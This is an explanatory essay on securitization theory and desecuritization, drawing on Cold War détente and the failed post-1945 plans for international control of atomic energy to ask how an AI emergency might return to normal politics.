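# Securitization and the return of existential risk to normal politics

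## What securitization is, and why some plans for AI depend on undoing it

In the study of international relations, securitization is the process through which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary political rules. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and became known as the Copenhagen School. The school's main statement of the idea is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Desecuritization, the reverse process, moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into normal politics, which here means that people can argue about it in public, bargain over it and trade it off against other things they want.

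Under some plans for advanced AI, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and only then deliberates about what it values and what sort of future to build. If it reaches safety through emergency measures, that deliberation can't begin until the emergency ends. Whether such emergencies do end is a political question, and securitization theory provides the terms for asking it.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

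Security studies traditionally dealt with military threats to states. In the 1980s reformers wanted to add the environment, welfare and migration. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought they had conceded too much to the traditional view by still assuming that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is better. He suggested looking at what happens when an official utters the word "security". He borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, meaning an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. A head of government who calls a development a security problem performs such an act by claiming a special right to use whatever means it takes to block it.

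The 1998 book divides this act into parts, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) collects its definitions. The speaker is the securitizing actor, usually a minister, a government or another member of a political, military or economic elite, because such a claim carries little weight from a stranger. The actor describes an existential threat, meaning a danger to the survival of something, which is called the referent object. This is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or the planet's climate, so long as it has a legitimate claim to survive. The actor then asks for extraordinary measures that people would refuse under ordinary rules, such as secrecy, suspended rights, war or decisions without debate. The request goes to an audience, the people or bodies whose acceptance the claim needs. The attempt is called a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization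 only when the audience accepts it.

In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, Buzan described securitization more briefly as an existential threat to something that a group values highly, leading to a call for emergency measures. He added that Wæver calls this "panic politics". Under this definition, military action is not always a security matter. Sending peacekeepers to Bosnia was ordinary foreign policy for the Danes because Denmark's own survival did not depend on it. Securitization is called macrosecuritization when its referent object is larger than a state, such as a bloc, a civilization or humanity. Buzan's example is the Cold War, which for decades set the priorities for all other security issues. The political scientist Nathan Sears has tried to explain why attempts at macrosecuritization on behalf of humanity as a whole have a poor record.

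### Why a move can fail

Wæver's early account gave most of the power to the speaker. He wrote in 1995 that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be one. But he also held that the possibility of failure is part of the meaning of the act. A leader who invokes survival and fails to convince people risks losing authority in general, as well as the particular argument. In the 1998 book, the audience decides. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, quotes the book as saying that an issue becomes a security issue "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The audience can also stop accepting it later. In the interview for Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan gives the example of the Vietnam War, where the securitization collapsed because Americans eventually stopped believing that the threat justified what their government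 was doing there.

The theory is probably weakest on what counts as acceptance. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that the argument gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, and they did not say how to measure resonance. One proposal treats a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so someone must still decide how much change is enough. Audiences also disagree with each other. *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair, then prime minister, failed to win the public's moral support but got formal support from Parliament, which was enough to go to war. The same problem can arise when ending an emergency, since the audience that has stopped believing in the threat may not have the power to lift the measures.

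Securitization theory explains how a claim that something is a threat wins acceptance, not whether the threat is real. It keeps the two questions separate because alarm corresponds only loosely to danger. In an interview with Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan gave an example he admits to being fond of, asteroids. Scientists know roughly how often rocks of various sizes hit the Earth, the technology to do something about them exists, and plenty of interest groups would gain from a programme. Yet no country had securitized the danger when he gave the interview, and he admitted that he did not know why. Societies can be too complacent about a threat as well as too paranoid. Saying that a government has securitized AI therefore leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Even if it is, it still makes sense to ask how the emergency affects politics and how it ends.

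### Two harms of the same size

In a hypothetical town, smoke from a nearby coal-fired power plant shortens the lives of about two hundred people a year. In another town, a missile from across the border kills two hundred people in an afternoon. The harms are about equal when counted in deaths. The smoke leads to inspections, a lawsuit, and perhaps a filter and a long dispute over who pays for it. The missile leads to a midnight cabinet meeting, closed airspace, secret briefings and quite possibly a retaliatory strike. A member of parliament who asked that evening whether the money for the response might save more lives in hospitals would get little support.

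The size of a harm cannot explain whether people treat it as a security threat. Daniel Deudney observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991 that disease, ageing and accidents routinely destroy life without anyone calling them threats to security. He listed intention as one difference between violence and pollution. Organizations plan violence with fairly definite aims, whereas pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities. Wæver similarly argued that the tradition of security concerns one actor trying to override another's will, so a harm that nobody intends fits it badly.

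Both worried about the effects of treating environmental problems as security problems despite the poor fit. Security thinking divides people into "us" and "them", and Deudney expected citizens to resent foreign pollution more than their own. It also favours centralized and secretive organizations, which are poorly suited to reforming farms and factories.

Still, the link with intention is only a tendency. A government could call the smoke an attack on the nation, and if the audience believed it, the smoke would become a security matter. The larger harm isn't reliably the one treated as an emergency, either. Critical Legal Thinking compares road deaths with terrorism: traffic kills many more people each year, and societies take those deaths as given, while governments have used terrorism since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights, and war.

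### What each way of handling a danger justifies

Riskification is an option between emergency and ordinary bargaining. It treats an issue as a standing risk that people manage by precaution, without an enemy or an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threats, which directly cause harm, as a missile does, from risks, which concern the conditions that make harm possible, such as old boilers, weak inspection and a town built downwind. Other writers had argued that risk had become the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to hypothetical dangers. Corry replied that risk politics follows a distinct logic, with its own advantages and dangers.

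*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares the options using a scheme adapted from Rhinard and colleagues.

| Treatment | How people describe the danger | What the response aims at | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Defence against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action |
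| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution, including safety margins |
| Normal politics | An issue that people can measure and adjust | The greatest overall benefit | Trade-offs against other goods |

The last column matters most here. If the power plant were treated as a threat, the government could seize the site overnight and classify its reasons. If it were treated as a risk, the government could set an emission limit well below the level at which people fall ill, and monitor the plant for as long as it runs. In normal politics, the town could decide that it wants the jobs and cheap electricity, and accept some smoke.

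Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle row "risk-based securitization", whereas Corry denies that it is securitization at all. Corry's usage is better for thinking about how emergencies end, because a safety margin leaves everyone free to argue about it, though it may last much longer than an emergency would. The distinction already appears in talk about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined twenty-five statements from American government bodies, technical organizations and news media. Government statements used both threat language and risk language. Two of the twenty-five statements used neither and read as ordinary politics.

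Another group of scholars, the Paris School, doubts that security researchers should focus on dramatic declarations. Its best-known figures include Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, and it studies security as routine administration, such as visa checklists, shared databases and cameras that are never switched off. Officials produce security through ordinary professional habits, without any minister having to declare a threat, and the line between normal and exceptional politics starts to blur. *‘Securitization’ revisited* counts the Paris School as part of the wider debate about what makes something a security problem, but not as part of securitization theory. That seems right, since researchers in the Copenhagen tradition study speeches and their reception, while those in the Paris tradition study files and procedures.

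The Copenhagen writers do allow for something close to it. Institutionalized securitization is emergency treatment so embedded in laws, agencies and budgets that nobody needs to argue for it again. A defence ministry, for example, does not have to argue every year that foreign armies are a threat. Emergency treatment can therefore continue after people stop discussing the emergency. Even if a parliament withdraws the declaration, the database, the staff and the habits may remain.

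### Ord's sequence

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known statement of the safety-first order in *The Precipice* (2020). The book is about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord estimated the total risk over the coming century at about one in six. The largest risk, at about one in ten, was from AI whose aims conflict with those of humans.

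His plan begins with existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. (Sears uses the same phrase for a policy framework that protects humanity's survival.) Humanity would need lasting safeguards, because one narrow escape doesn't remove later risks. If a risk of one in six came round every century, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%. After existential security comes the long reflection, a period in which humanity deliberates about its values and which futures would be best. Humanity makes irreversible choices, such as how far to remake its own biology, only after this deliberation.

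There is a strong case for preventing extinction first and choosing values later. Protection from extinction is urgent, and people can deliberate about values only if they survive. Reflection benefits from time, and a hasty choice of values could be as permanent as extinction.

Ord does not call for emergency rule, and the sequence does not strictly require it. Governments could in principle reach existential security through precaution and treaties, which would be riskification on a very large scale. But if they get there by treating AI as a threat to survival, the plan depends on desecuritization, because the long reflection needs open argument and an emergency justifies restricting it.

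Wæver's 1995 argument that security and insecurity are not opposites is awkward for any such plan. In his account, people in both conditions see a threat, and the difference is whether they have a response to it. Either way, they organize their politics around the threat. The alternative is a condition in which people no longer discuss the subject in terms of threat and security. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" because he thought people reach that condition by moving away from the language of security, and that more security only keeps them using it.

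Existential security as Ord defines it, with safeguards keeping the risk low, looks much like security in Wæver's sense, which is a threat with a working response. Reaching it would not by itself restore normal politics. The safeguards might become as routine as building codes, and scholars who have since distinguished several forms of desecuritization could count that as one of them. But someone would have to make the safeguards routine, because that does not happen automatically when the risk falls.

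### Three meanings of "return to normal politics"

Suppose governments treat AI as an emergency. They close the leading laboratories, classify the research and require licences for advanced chips. Ten years later, a minister announces that AI has returned to normal politics. What has the minister claimed?

Undoing securitization may mean that the security measures have ended, so that the licences have lapsed, the files are open and the laboratories may work as they like. Anyone can check the formal rules in the statute book, but the Paris School's work suggests checking the agencies and databases as well.

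Undoing securitization may also mean that people openly debate the issue again. Legislators, journalists and citizens can ask whether the restrictions are justified, and nobody treats a person who says no as a traitor. Open debate can return while the measures stay in force. For example, a country can control explosives strictly while people argue freely about the controls. The measures can also end without open debate, if the government lets the licences lapse but keeps the evidence secret, or if people have lost the habit of questioning them.

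The minister might also mean that value deliberation is taking place, that is, open public argument about which ends a society or an AI system should serve. The long reflection needs this, but nothing in securitization theory implies that normal politics will include it. Normal politics, in the table's sense, is about trade-offs, such as jobs against smoke. A legislature could bargain publicly and in good faith for years over the price of chip licences and the liability of developers without ever discussing what powerful AI systems should be for.

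## Détente in Europe: the case from which the idea of desecuritization came

The idea of desecuritization comes from détente, the slow and uneven easing of conflict between the American and Soviet blocs in Europe from 1960 to 1990. People came to argue more openly during this period, though the weapons stayed where they were. Wæver wrote in 1995 that the period had given him the framework for treating security as a speech act. He was working on a practical problem faced by people in Eastern Europe who wanted to change their societies. Almost anything they tried could give their rulers a reason to invoke security and crush it.

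### Reassuring the people in power

Change in Cold War Europe was close to impossible without some consent from the people in power. Nuclear weapons made it too dangerous to move borders by war. Eastern governments could put down unrest with their own police or, failing that, Soviet tanks, as in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Western governments had firm enough support at home that they worried mostly about Soviet forces and diplomacy. Eastern governments lacked that support and feared their own populations, so they widened the meaning of security to include the economy and foreign interference. They saw almost any contact with Western society as something that could be destabilizing, even a foreign newspaper or a visit from a relative in the West.

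Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, explained his policy towards the East as stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it. The reasoning was that if Western governments accepted the existing borders and dealt with the Eastern regimes as legitimate, those regimes would have less to fear. They would then have fewer excuses for treating travel, trade or criticism as an attack on the state, and people inside the country would gain some room to argue and organize. The political scientist Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges, meaning problems that a government handles by ordinary political, economic or cultural means. Reformers had to keep their demands below the level at which rulers would invoke security, or negotiate to raise that level.

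Much of this negotiation took place in the Helsinki process, a series of East–West conferences that produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Diplomats sorted its subjects into "baskets", and the third covered contacts between people, information, culture and education. Wæver reads the third-basket talks as a dispute over how far Eastern governments could use extraordinary measures to limit contact with the West. "Human rights" became the label for much the same dispute. A government that had signed a text on reuniting families could still refuse an exit permit in the name of security, but other signatories could now ask it to explain the refusal.

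In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Lene Hansen (2011) reread Wæver's writing from the late 1980s and found him less hopeful than the 1995 essay suggests. He did not expect anyone to solve the East–West conflict, but he wanted governments to manage it without violence and to claim emergency rights less often, so that more and more dealings across the border would become purely economic, social or political.

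### How the appeal to security failed in 1989

The communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe fell within months of each other in 1989, and many observers noticed that they had collapsed from the centre rather than gradually losing ground to opposition movements at the edges. Some observers blamed the dismal economies of the 1980s. Wæver accepted that as part of the cause but thought it insufficient, because the regimes had long lacked legitimacy. What was new in 1989 was that they lost support among their own elites.

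In earlier crises the ruling party had sacrificed its leader, and the successor had called for the restoration of order. It hardly mattered whether the successor's account of the crisis was true. Loyal officials supported it because it came from the top, and their loyalty allowed the leadership to impose its will on everyone else. But each crisis needed a new explanation, and continued economic failure made the explanations harder to produce. When the last crisis came, nobody wanted to take the leader's place and call for order.

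Wæver describes this as a speech act that failed. He admits that the failure surprised him, although he had written about the possibility earlier that year. In his account, the audience that counted was the inner circle, because its members gave the orders and commanded the police. Most citizens had stopped believing their governments years before, but the emergency powers failed only when the inner circle stopped responding. Wæver adds in a note that the elites also resisted so little because some of them were turning their political power into positions in the new capitalist economy, so they had less to lose.

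Détente contributed to this at most indirectly. Wæver claims that thirty years of negotiated limits softened the Eastern societies enough to make another kind of change possible. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe an Eastern Europe without détente. It is safer to treat the period as containing two exits: a slow, partial one that governments negotiated deliberately, and a sudden, nearly complete one that Wæver's strategy of reassuring the elites was not designed to produce.

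### Wæver's three options

Bourbeau and Vuori's *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization* summarizes a 2000 chapter in which Wæver listed three options for people who want less security in politics. They can avoid talking about an issue in terms of security to begin with. If it is already a security issue, they can keep the response from setting off a security dilemma, a spiral in which each side's precautions frighten the other into taking more. Or they can move the issue back into normal politics.

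Détente involved all three. Western governments tried to persuade Eastern ones not to call cultural exchange or family visits "security" matters. On the military side, where neither bloc would stop treating the other as a threat, they aimed for mutual reassurance. They also used the third basket to try to bring back into politics some matters that Eastern rulers had long treated as questions of survival.

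Not securitizing is the easiest of the three options, because it leaves no agencies to close or files to open. Bourbeau and Vuori complain that most research overlooks it and treats desecuritization as something that happens only after securitization. They argue that people can also make desecuritizing moves while a threat claim is still forming, to keep the issue from becoming a security matter. The second option, which is to accept that the emergency will continue and try to stop it from getting worse, also gets too little attention. It may be the only option available when two armed rivals distrust each other.

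### Why it is harder to leave an emergency than to enter one

A government can start an emergency with one successful claim, but Hansen points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by declaring that it is no longer a threat. The declaration still uses the language of security, and it invites people to ask whether it is true. People leave that language by talking about something else, for instance by discussing a border's customs forms and bus timetables. In Hansen's account, people come to agree that an old enemy is harmless and stop speaking of threats at the same time, as they begin to deal with the enemy as something other than an enemy.

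Some scholars have concluded that security issues can only fade away and that nobody can remove them deliberately. Bourbeau and Vuori answer that empirical studies keep finding political actors who try to do so. Brandt and the Helsinki negotiators acted on purpose. The lack of a formula therefore seems to make desecuritization indirect but not impossible. Jackson Preece also notes that a desecuritizing move, like a securitizing one, succeeds only when its target audience accepts it.

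Secrecy makes that acceptance harder to obtain. When an audience agrees to emergency measures, it usually also agrees that the government may withhold information, which Hansen calls a leap of faith. The government can then withhold the facts that might have made the public want to end the emergency. Under ordinary rules, opponents can force a government to change its policy by winning the argument, but secrecy may leave them unable to make it. This problem became severe with atomic energy after 1945.

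Once securitization is institutionalized, opponents have no claim to dispute, because an agency can carry on with its inspections without anyone arguing that there is a threat. Officials may also adopt milder language without changing the practice. In Hansen's example, a government may stop calling immigrants a threat and say instead that they would be better helped closer to home, while keeping the same border controls.

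She thinks such arrangements can still be challenged. If somebody publicizes a routine practice, the politicians responsible for it must defend it in their own names or cut it back. That seems right, but somebody outside the agency has to know about the practice first, so secrecy and routine do more damage together than either would alone.

Even a successful desecuritization can rarely be dated exactly. Bourbeau and Vuori report that researchers who follow an issue over many years have trouble finding a definite end to its treatment as a threat, and that issues sometimes return to the security agenda after leaving it.

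### Hansen's four forms

Hansen sorted the published case studies into four forms of desecuritization. For each, she asked what had become of the enemy and whether there was room for public debate. She treats the forms as ideal types, so a real case can combine them.

Détente is her model for change through stabilization, in which people stop discussing an issue in terms of security while the larger conflict remains in the background. She suggests that the position of Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries may be a later example. Under pressure from the European Union, governments that wanted to join it settled minority disputes without force or threatening language. But the calm may have depended on both sides continuing to accommodate each other. Tension returned in early 2011, when Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad and Slovakia saw the grants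 as nationalist. Stabilization reopens debate on the issues that the two sides have agreed to treat as ordinary, but not on the central conflict.

In replacement, one issue leaves the security agenda as another enters it. Pinar Bilgin studied Turkey after 1999 and denied that the country had desecuritized its politics across the board. Groups in Turkish society had themselves learned to use the language of security, and they applied it to other issues and presented European Union membership as the solution. The old issue may well become open to debate, but the society still has subjects on which dissent looks disloyal.

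Rearticulation goes furthest, because it offers a political solution to the grievance behind the threat. One of Hansen's examples is the Murmansk Initiative of 1987, in which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to take non-military questions in the Arctic off his country's security agenda. Another is the border between Denmark and Germany, which the two sides fought over in 1848–50 and 1864. A referendum in 1920 and later policies to protect the minority on each side moved the dispute into politics, and hardly anyone disputes the border now.

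Rearticulation is the only one of the four that fully reopens debate on the issue itself, but good will does not fully explain it. In both of Hansen's main examples, one side could no longer sustain its old policy. She notes that Germany had just lost a world war when it accepted the referendum, and that the Soviet Union was close to economic and political bankruptcy when Gorbachev changed course.

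Silencing removes an issue from security without opening it to debate. Megan MacKenzie studied Sierra Leone after its civil war, where international agencies and their local partners called female ex-fighters abductees, camp followers, domestic workers and sex slaves. The agencies feared that male ex-fighters might restart the war, and paid for programmes to return them to civilian life. Nobody feared the women, and they went without that help. Some scholars might not count this as desecuritization, since the issue never reached normal politics. Hansen does, because everyone had treated the group the women belonged to as a security matter during the war, and the women then dropped out of view.

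There can be reasons to want an issue to drop out of public debate. Hansen imagines governments handing HIV/AIDS over to technical managers after an affordable cure arrives, which might protect the funding and keep the old fears from coming back. But people can stop discussing an issue without settling it. Hansen describes how people in post-war Yugoslavia could not openly discuss the atrocities that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians revived those memories to rally people against each other.

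### Roe and Jutila on minorities

In *Securitization and minority rights* (2004), Paul Roe argued, roughly, that desecuritization is impossible for any group that can exist only by seeing itself as under threat. His argument rests on what Wæver calls societal security, which concerns the survival of a group's identity rather than the sovereignty of a state.

Roe began with a strategy that Jef Huysmans had proposed for immigration, which tries to dissolve the threatening category by drawing attention to a person's other identities. Once the public sees that "a migrant" is also a nurse, a tenant and a parent, the label matters less. Roe thought this might work for individual migrants. But a national minority claims its language schools and representation as a group, and if the group identity dissolves, so does what the rights protect. A minority that seeks to preserve itself must therefore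 be concerned with its own survival, and Roe concluded that desecuritizing minority rights may in certain cases be "logically impossible". EuropeNow's *Securitization and Minority Rights* summarizes his alternative as managing the issue through liberal democratic policies that let both the minority and the majority feel secure.

Matti Jutila replied in 2006 in an article subtitled "Against Determinism", which located the problem in exclusive stories about identity and political community, such as the story that a state belongs to one nation and that everyone else in it is a guest. People have changed these stories before and can change them again. If they did, a minority could keep its identity and its collective claims without anyone having to treat it as a danger. Roe (2006) defended his position later that year in *Reconstructing identities or managing minorities?*, whose title sums up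 the choice between the two positions.

Jutila has the stronger logical argument, because a group can want to continue without believing that someone is trying to destroy it. The Danish–German border is a counterexample, since Hansen observes that the minorities there did not make new security claims about their own identity after the dispute ended. But Roe was writing about certain cases, and Hansen reads him as concerned mainly with Central and Eastern Europe. Where a state has recently tried to absorb a minority, members of that minority have good reason to worry, and new stories about the nation may take generations to become believable.

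The two were also partly discussing different things. Roe has described the desecuritization of minority rights much more concretely, as a government reversing its own measures by letting the minority organize, ending secret police surveillance and making the minority's demands legal again. A government could do all of that while the minority still worried about its future. EuropeNow's *Identity and Desecuritisation* describes a later answer to Roe by Bahar Rumelili, who separates ontological security, a stable sense of who one is, from physical security. Under this distinction, a group's attachment to its identity need not be treated as fear of an enemy.

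Europe's attempts to manage minority issues give some support to Roe's pessimism. In 1992 the states of the Helsinki process created a High Commissioner on National Minorities as "an instrument of conflict prevention". Kemp (2022) reports in *Politics and National Minorities* that critics say this mandate itself securitizes minorities, because the commissioner becomes involved when tensions could develop into conflict. Galbreath and McEvoy similarly argue in *European organizations and minority rights in Europe* that the European Union required candidate countries to protect minorities because it already saw minorities as a security problem, and that protecting or empowering them was not the main aim. Wæver had seen the same pressure from the Union as a success for desecuritization. Both readings can be partly true, because the disputes became calmer but the fear of war remained the reason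 for attending to them.

### Behnke on replacement

In *No way out* (2006), Andreas Behnke argued more broadly that when a threat loses its hold on people's imaginations, a more stirring one will replace it. He relied on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who held that a political community cannot exist without distinguishing its friends from its enemies. On this view, Hansen's second form, replacement, is the only kind of exit, because when an old enemy stops being one, another soon takes its place.

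Many cases seem to fit this pattern, in which new security issues appear as old ones recede. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat found that Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran moved out of the realm of security while Northern Iraq was moving into it. Bourbeau and Vuori present the reconciliation of China and Russia as rearticulation, because the two states gave up a hostility dating from the 1960s, but also record that the new partners came to treat terrorism, separatism and religious extremism as shared threats. Wæver saw something similar after the Cold War. By late 1989 a leading strategic studies journal was devoting an issue to the environment, migration and drugs, and he thought that security establishments took up such subjects partly to stay relevant and keep their staff employed. Western leaders soon began to describe instability itself as the enemy.

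These examples show that replacement is common, but not that it is inevitable. Governments add items to their security agendas all the time, so anyone who looks for a new threat after an old one has faded will nearly always find one. A case would support Behnke only if the new threat appeared because the old one had gone. Wæver's remark about security establishments suggests a possible mechanism, but it has more to do with budgets and careers than with what a political community needs in order to exist.

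The replacement can also be milder. Hansen discusses Wæver's suggestion that after 1945 Europe's "other", the thing it defined itself against, became its own past. Europeans treated a return to their old wars as the danger to avoid. This is still a threat, but it makes people suspicious of their own side and gives neighbours a reason to cooperate. Hansen doubts that Schmitt would have recognized it as an enemy.

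Behnke's argument implies that a country will always have some enemy. Even if that is true, any given issue can still return to ordinary politics and open debate for good. But the methods of emergency government stay in use on other issues, so officials can readily apply them to the old one again.

### What détente achieved, and for whom

Détente shows that political debate can resume before a danger has gone away. Both blocs kept their nuclear weapons and still saw each other as rivals, but diplomats argued in public over travel, family visits and the treatment of dissidents, which Eastern governments had claimed were matters of survival. Some of these arguments were about how a society should treat its members, which comes close to value deliberation. The diplomats could take part much more safely than the Eastern citizens whose lives they were discussing.

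The gains were easy to reverse because governments still had their old powers and could use them again. Poland's government did so in December 1981, six years after the Helsinki Final Act was signed, when it declared martial law to suppress the independent trade union Solidarity.

The strategy also favoured the regimes already in power, since it worked by making them feel safe. Hansen records that in the late 1980s Wæver thought countries would harm détente by leaving their alliances on their own, and that he opposed direct government support for opposition movements in the other bloc. He knew that critics could accuse him of siding with the status quo, but he argued that there was no other way to ease relations in a conflict with no solution in sight. He had reason to think so at the time, but the revolutions of 1989 soon showed that more was possible. The strategy also required patience,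 and a dissident in prison could wait years for a benefit that might never come.

Détente also needed an opponent whom governments were willing to recognize and reassure. Hansen found no equivalent in the war on terror, where Western governments had no intention of accepting al-Qaeda as a legitimate party. When that war seemed to be receding, these governments explained the change by saying that Iraq and Afghanistan were now stable enough for local forces to take over.

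## Atomic energy after 1945: emergency treatment that became permanent

The nuclear weapons that détente left in place had been under emergency rules from the beginning. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, an army programme so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in April 1945. Few of those who knew about it objected, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. That fear no longer applied by the end of the war, and for about a year and a half people in Washington seriously considered putting the bomb under international control and making most of the science behind it public.

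### The scientists' appeal

Some scientists had raised the idea during the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before an arms race could start, and Churchill remarked privately that Bohr ought to be confined. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned the War Department that the American monopoly would not last, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make an agreement on control harder to reach. Both appeals were secret, so hardly anyone outside the government's inner circle could respond to them.

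After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. They formed associations, lobbied Congress and argued publicly that there was no lasting secret and no defence. Other countries already knew the physics and would have the bomb within years, they said, so only an agreement that covered everyone could make anyone safe. Some Manhattan Project scientists went further and campaigned for a world government led by scientific expertise. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, follows their campaign from the end of the war until the first Soviet test in 1949.

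This was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity. The threat was the weapon itself, whoever owned it, and the proposed extraordinary measure was for states to give up control of their most powerful technology. This would not necessarily have made politics more open, because ordinary citizens might have found a world authority run by experts as hard to question as a national one.

In November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly's first resolution created the commission in January 1946.

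### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied much of the thinking.

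Their report, which the State Department published in March 1946, started from the technical difficulty that a uranium mine or a reactor looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If states kept these facilities and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge intentions at every plant, and the consultants doubted that able people would want that job.

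The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage, from mining to producing material that could be used in bombs. States could still do safer work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. A government caught mining uranium for itself would be breaking the rules whatever purpose it claimed, so nobody would have to guess at its motives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and could respond with the plants on theirs. The United States would share its knowledge in stages as the authority took over, so the plan also offered a way out of wartime secrecy.

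Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the UN commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Lewis-Jones, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, 2025). He had added penalties for states that broke the agreement, and permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto over them.

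Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, with the veto intact. Each plan required the other side to act first. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy theirs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. Meanwhile, in July, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll.

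The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to have any effect, and talks in 1947 brought no agreement. Baruch's insistence on punishing violators without a veto probably contributed less to the failure than critics have long claimed, because Stalin was pressing ahead with his own bomb and showed no sign of wanting the original version of the plan either.

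### A law that waited for an agreement

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, while Baruch was still negotiating at the UN. The scientists had fought an earlier bill that would have given the army a large role, and they won on this point because the act put atomic energy under a five-member civilian commission. It also gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and barred private patents on weapons.

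The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, wherever it comes from, until the commission decides that it can be published. Other information normally becomes secret only after an official reads a document and decides that publishing it would do harm. People later called restricted data "born secret". Read literally, the rule could apply even to an idea that a physicist has while working alone at home.

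Yet the act contained an exit condition. It prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive uses existed. It also provided that a later international arrangement would override any conflicting part of the act. These provisions left room for an agreement at the UN, but that agreement depended on the Soviet Union, the country from which the act was meant to keep atomic secrets. Once the talks failed, nothing in the act obliged Congress to reconsider the secrecy.

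Civilian control was also weaker in practice than in the statute. According to *Atomic governance*, a historical thesis on the American programme from 1945 to 1958, the armed forces feared losing money and influence after the war, and gained de facto control through alliances with congressmen and private contractors. This is institutionalized securitization. The officers did not need to invent a Soviet threat, but protecting their money and influence gave them reasons to keep the programme in its emergency form, however large the threat was.

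The conference paper *Technology, politics, and the secretization of nuclear knowledge* (2026) argues that the separate treatment of nuclear secrets is more a product of history than a technological necessity. The Acheson–Lilienthal report supports this view. Its consultants knew as much about the dangers as anyone and still thought that most of the secrecy could end, provided that an international body controlled the mines and plants.

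### Sears on why humanity's claim loses

Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on cases of this kind. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, quotes Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when somebody with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers extraordinary action as a way to survive, but states respond too weakly to remove or sufficiently reduce the danger.

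Sears explains this failure as the result of a contest between two stories. In humanity securitization, the referent object is the species, and the remedy is joint restraint, including limits on sovereignty. In national securitization, the referent object is the state, the threat is a rival, and the remedy is to become stronger than that rival. No world body has the authority to decide between the two stories, so the great powers are both the main speakers and the main audience. Macrosecuritization can succeed if they agree that the common danger comes first, but it fails if they fear each other more.

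Three variables influence which story prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each story have over their governments, and what political leaders believe about the threat. In 1945 and 1946, all three worked against international control. The war had destroyed two great powers, and the American nuclear monopoly made the balance between the remaining two lopsided and temporary. The scientists had public sympathy, but their opponents had the ministries and the congressional committees on their side, and Deogin describes the scientists as "utterly outmanoeuvred". *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about a 2026 journal article, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control and suggests that Stalin never considered it.

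In the theory's terms, atomic energy still received emergency treatment after the plan failed. Governments took extraordinary measures on a vast scale, but their aim was to protect states from each other. Macrosecuritization failure can therefore produce more secrecy and less debate than success would have.

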